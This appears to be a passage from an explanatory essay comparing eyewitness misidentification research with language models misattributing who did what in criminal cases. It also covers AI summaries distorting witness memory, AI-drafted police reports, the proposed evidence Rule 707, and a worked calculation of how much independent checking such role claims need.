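Unconscious transference, in which a witness identifies an innocent bystander as the culprit, closely resembles a one-sided role reversal. Thorley describes an experiment by Buckhout in which 141 unsuspecting students saw a stranger carry out a staged assault on a professor while a bystander stood nearby. Seven weeks later, the students tried to pick out the attacker from six photographs, including one of the bystander. Only 40 percent chose the attacker, and 25 percent chose the bystander. If the other 60 percent had been spread evenly over the five wrong photographs, 12 percent would have chosen the bystander, so having been at the scene roughly doubled his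 chance of being blamed.

Ross and colleagues, whom Thorley cites, suggest two ways this can happen. A witness may take a bystander's familiar face as a sign of guilt without consciously remembering the bystander. Or the witness may remember both people but mix up the two memories. The first is much like a model that recognises Ravi's name from 400 crime stories and answers on that basis. The second is closer to a binding error.

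Knowing who a bystander is doesn't always keep a witness from wrongly accusing them. *False Memories of Familiar Faces* describes the case of Dewey and Gerald Davis, who were convicted of abduction and sexual assault after a family friend wrongly accused them. The friend knew both men's names and why they looked familiar.

Psychologists have also studied how memory binds the elements of an event together. *The binding structure of event elements in episodic memory* reports three experiments on whether people who remember one element of an event are also more likely to remember the others. In two of them they were, provided that one element was animate. In *Agency effects on the binding of event elements in episodic memory*, Schreiner, Bröder and Meiser ran six experiments and found no sign that an agent improves binding, so the earlier result may not mean that memory organises events around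 whoever acts. Both papers measured whether people retrieve the parts of an event together, not whether they remember who did what to whom, so neither gives a rate of role reversals to compare with a model's.

Other people's accounts can also lead someone to blame the wrong person. In an experiment by Miller and Loftus, participants read a story about an argument among six students that ended in an assault, and saw a picture of each student. The researchers then asked half of the participants a leading question implying that an innocent student, the one in the hat, was the attacker. Three days later, 24 percent of this group identified that student as the attacker, compared with 6 percent of the others.

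Thorley tested whether a written statement has the same effect. In the study, 168 adults watched a 71-second video, made for police training, in which a woman buys a stolen camera in a pub while another woman sits at the same table. They then read a statement by an invented witness, described as either 21 or 82 years old, who blamed the buyer, the other woman or just "one of the ladies". A week later, they answered a questionnaire in which they could pick who bought the camera or choose "don't know".

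When the 21-year-old had blamed the wrong woman, just over 40 percent of participants (about 12 people) blamed that woman too. In every other group, including the one in which the 82-year-old made the same false claim, fewer than 8 percent did. Each group had only 28 people, but the gap is large. Participants also rated the older witness as less credible, which suggests that they discounted her statement.

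### Where the comparison fails

If a user asks a model how it knows that Ravi committed the fraud, its explanation may have no connection with whatever produced the claim. A witness who blames the wrong person has usually seen the right one, and the error arises between seeing and reporting. A lawyer can look for it by asking about the light, the distance or what the witness had heard from others. A model recalling from training did not see the event, so a user can't question it in the same way.

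A model's mistake can also reach more people than a witness's. A student in Buckhout's experiment who accuses the wrong man is one of 141 witnesses to the assault, and most of the others won't make the same mistake. A popular model can give thousands of people the same false account of Ravi, and none of them has anything to compare it with.

A model can reread an article that is still in its prompt, whereas a witness can't watch an event again unless someone filmed it. This makes recall from context easier to check than human memory, but the advantage doesn't apply to answers recalled from training.

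### If 98 answers in 100 are right

To illustrate, suppose a model answers 10,000 questions about real people involved in criminal cases and gives the right role 98% of the time. It would give the wrong role in 200 answers.

A user might ask each question twice and trust only the answers that match. How much this helps depends on how often the second answer repeats a mistake in the first. We assume that each question has only two possible answers, so two wrong answers always match, and that the second answer, like the first, is right 98 percent of the time.

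| Second source | Repeats an error | Answers that agree | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent witness or record | 2% of the time | 9,608 | 4 (0.04%) |
| Different model | 10% | 9,640 | 20 (0.2%) |
| Same model again | 90% | 9,960 | 180 (1.8%) |

An independent source makes the same mistake only by chance, so checking against it leaves 200 × 0.02 = 4 wrong answers undetected. Checking with the same model relies on the same weights and false associations. If the model repeats 90 percent of its errors, the check lowers the user's error rate only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent, and probably makes the user much more confident.

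The odds that the first answer is right are 9,800 to 200, or 49 to 1. Agreement from an independent source multiplies these odds by 0.98 / 0.02 = 49, which gives about 2,400 to 1. Agreement from the same model raises them only to 9,780 to 180, or about 54 to 1. Human witnesses can lose their independence too, as Thorley's participants did when they read someone else's statement. How independent two models are depends largely on whether they learned about the case from the same articles.

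When the model describes someone as the culprit, it is less likely to be right than the 98 percent suggests, because most people who appear in crime coverage are not culprits. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people were culprits, that the other 9,000 were victims, witnesses, investigators or reporters, and that every error about the 9,000 turned an innocent person into the culprit. The model would correctly identify 980 culprits and wrongly describe 180 innocent people as culprits, so 15.5 percent of the 1,160 people it described as culprits would be innocent. If only half of its errors about innocent people took this form, the share would be 8.4 percent. Fairly accurate medical tests for rare diseases can produce many false alarms for the same reason.

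### AI summaries and a witness's memory

The example assumes that the person checking the answer has reliable knowledge to check it against. Even an eyewitness may not. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* that reading an AI summary of an event can change what a witness remembers.

ScholarPeer's *A Misleading AI Summary Can Warp What You Remember* (2026) first tested AI summaries of two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at an intersection and hits a pedestrian. The videos were nearly identical, but one had a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were asked for facts only, and each summarised each video five times, which gave 20 summaries. The researchers compared every summary with a list of 19 key details about who did what, when and where.

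On average the summaries left out 51.6 percent of the key details, and 19 of the 20 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports between 7 and 21 mistakes per summary, including extra vehicles and pedestrians. In one summary, the pedestrian stays off the road. Leaving out the collision removes both roles, the driver who hit someone and the victim. These results are poor, but they come from two cartoonish clips, one prompt and two models that already have successors, so they are not a general error rate.

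In the memory experiment, 331 people watched one of the videos. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and took a test with two options per question. Some of the summaries named the wrong sign. The researchers had added this error themselves, using AI-written sentences from other summaries, to control exactly what was false.

Among people who had read an accurate summary, 83.6 percent remembered the right sign, compared with 44.8 percent of those who had read a misleading one. Guessing would give 50 percent. Still, 96.6 percent of the misled readers could tell whether the video took place by day or at night, so they hadn't forgotten all of it.

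The researchers told some participants that an AI wrote the summary and others that a person did. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that neither this nor how much participants trusted AI made a difference. Thorley's participants discounted a witness they found less credible. Readers of an AI summary apparently didn't discount it in the same way, so a label saying "written by AI" may offer little protection.

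Sim and colleagues' finding was about memory of a sign, and they did not test whether a summary can change a witness's memory of who hit whom. Thorley's experiment makes this plausible, since a false statement about a role shifted the blame, but that statement was attributed to a human. Chatbots can also suggest things through questions. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn’t just lie* describes an experiment led by Pat Pataranutaporn in which people watched footage of an armed robbery. A chatbot then asked some of them misleading questions, which altered their accounts of the robbery.

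*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. In this study, 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory and changed how they saw the incident, particularly if they identified strongly with the police. But two safeguards largely worked. People did better when they actively monitored the report for errors, or watched the body-camera footage, than when they simply read the report. They had learned about the incident from text, so an officer who was at the scene might respond differently.

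### Police reports

Police departments already use this kind of software. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, sells Draft One, which drafts an officer's report from the camera's audio. The company claims that it halves the time a report takes, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026), and this appeals to short-staffed departments. Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, has spoken of freeing up a quarter of an officer's time. In September, ABC 10 News San Diego's *Police departments are turning to AI for help writing up their reports* (2026) described a small but growing number of users in Michigan, where the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

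Whether Draft One saves time is disputed. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, tried it for three months and decided not to keep it, and the article's headline states that such reports don't save time. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) argues that even if the reports are easier to write, nothing suggests that they are any better. Techdirt is a persistent critic of Axon, but the distinction is fair, because the time saved doesn't show whether a report has the right person as the aggressor.

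Techdirt also describes an AI-drafted report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog. Any reviewer would catch that error, but a report that swaps the caller and the suspect is far more dangerous because it reads like an ordinary report. Working from audio may make such swaps easier. Suppose Dana and Lee each accuse the other of throwing the first punch, and the camera picks up both voices. The software has to work out which voice belongs to whom, and the words alone may not be enough to tell. This is conjecture, as the published criticism gives no rate of role errors in police reports.

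Having an officer who was present read and approve the draft, which is the usual reassurance, would restore the access and accountability that the model lacks. But the officer is the kind of reader whose memory Sim and colleagues found to be at risk. The officer also receives the draft before writing anything down, so there may be no earlier account to compare it with.

Someone outside the department could catch errors by comparing drafts with final reports and footage. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, concluded from public records that Draft One seems deliberately designed to avoid such audits (*Axon’s Draft One Is Designed To Defy Transparency*, Techdirt, 2025). If a department can't show which sentences the software wrote, a defence lawyer can't find out whether the officer or the model first called the client the attacker.

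### Evidence rules

American federal courts have no special rule for AI evidence. A committee of judges and lawyers proposed one, Rule 707, and released it for public comment in August 2025. Under the proposal, "machine-generated" evidence that one side presents without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's reliability standards for experts if it would count as expert opinion coming from a person.

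The committee's reason was accountability. The rule against hearsay excludes many second-hand statements because the other side can't question the person who made them. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process, so that rule probably doesn't apply. The committee's main worry in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) is that errors will go undetected in the program. Its draft notes mention a technician who types in a question and prints out the answer without knowing whether the system is reliable. Most people who use a chatbot don't know this either.

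The proposal drew testimony at two hearings and more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association supported acting now because, they said, AI evidence is already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet and wanted to wait. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that "machine-generated," read literally, could cover any computer printout.

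In May 2026 the committee decided to redraft the rule instead of advancing it, and planned a small conference on it for the autumn. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof of reliability in exceptional circumstances. No version could take effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

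Even then, the rule would probably not cover a plain claim about who did what. It applies to output that resembles expert opinion, such as a program's judgement that two works of art are similar. "Ravi defrauded Kim" is the kind of claim an ordinary witness makes, and a court would normally hear it only from someone with first-hand knowledge. A judge would therefore need other grounds to exclude a chatbot's answer, and probably has them. AI-drafted police reports are a harder case, because once an officer signs the report it looks like the officer's own account.

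### Using a role claim

Outside a courtroom, readers have to decide for themselves how much to rely on a model's answer. An uncited claim about someone's role is best treated as a lead to check. ChatGPT's answers about Brian Hood often gave the right names, dates and places but got his role wrong. A reader who searched for those details would have found the bribery case and learned that Hood was a whistleblower in it.

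If there is a source, the reader needs to find the sentence that shows who did what to whom, and check whether the source reports an accusation or a conviction. A page that mentions both people and the crime isn't enough, since a page about Ravi's reporting on the trial would mention them too. If the page has only a byline and a headline about fraud, it doesn't support the claim that Ravi committed fraud.

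A second source helps check a model's claim about a person to the extent that it could be right when the model is wrong. A court record can help, as can a reporter who attended the trial. Asking the same chatbot again in a new window adds very little, and a website that copied its text from a chatbot adds nothing.

People who saw an event should write down their own account before they read an AI summary of it, because afterwards they may not be able to tell which details they remember and which came from the summary. Anyone who has to approve a summary should actively look for errors in it, using the footage if there is any.

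How much checking is enough depends on the harm from a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is true, *B* the benefit of repeating it if it is, and *H* the harm if it isn't. Repeating it does more good than harm on average only if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

If wrongly calling someone a fraudster does 20 times as much harm as correctly identifying one does good, the claim should be at least 95.2 percent likely to be true. In the illustrative example, only 84.5 percent of the people the model described as culprits were culprits, so the model's output alone is not enough. Asking the model again would raise the figure to about 86 percent. Confirmation from one independent source that is right 98 percent of the time would instead raise it to 99.6 percent. If the claim is only that Ravi covered the trial, a mistake does little harm, perhaps no more than the good a correct claim does,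 so a probability just above 50 percent would be enough.
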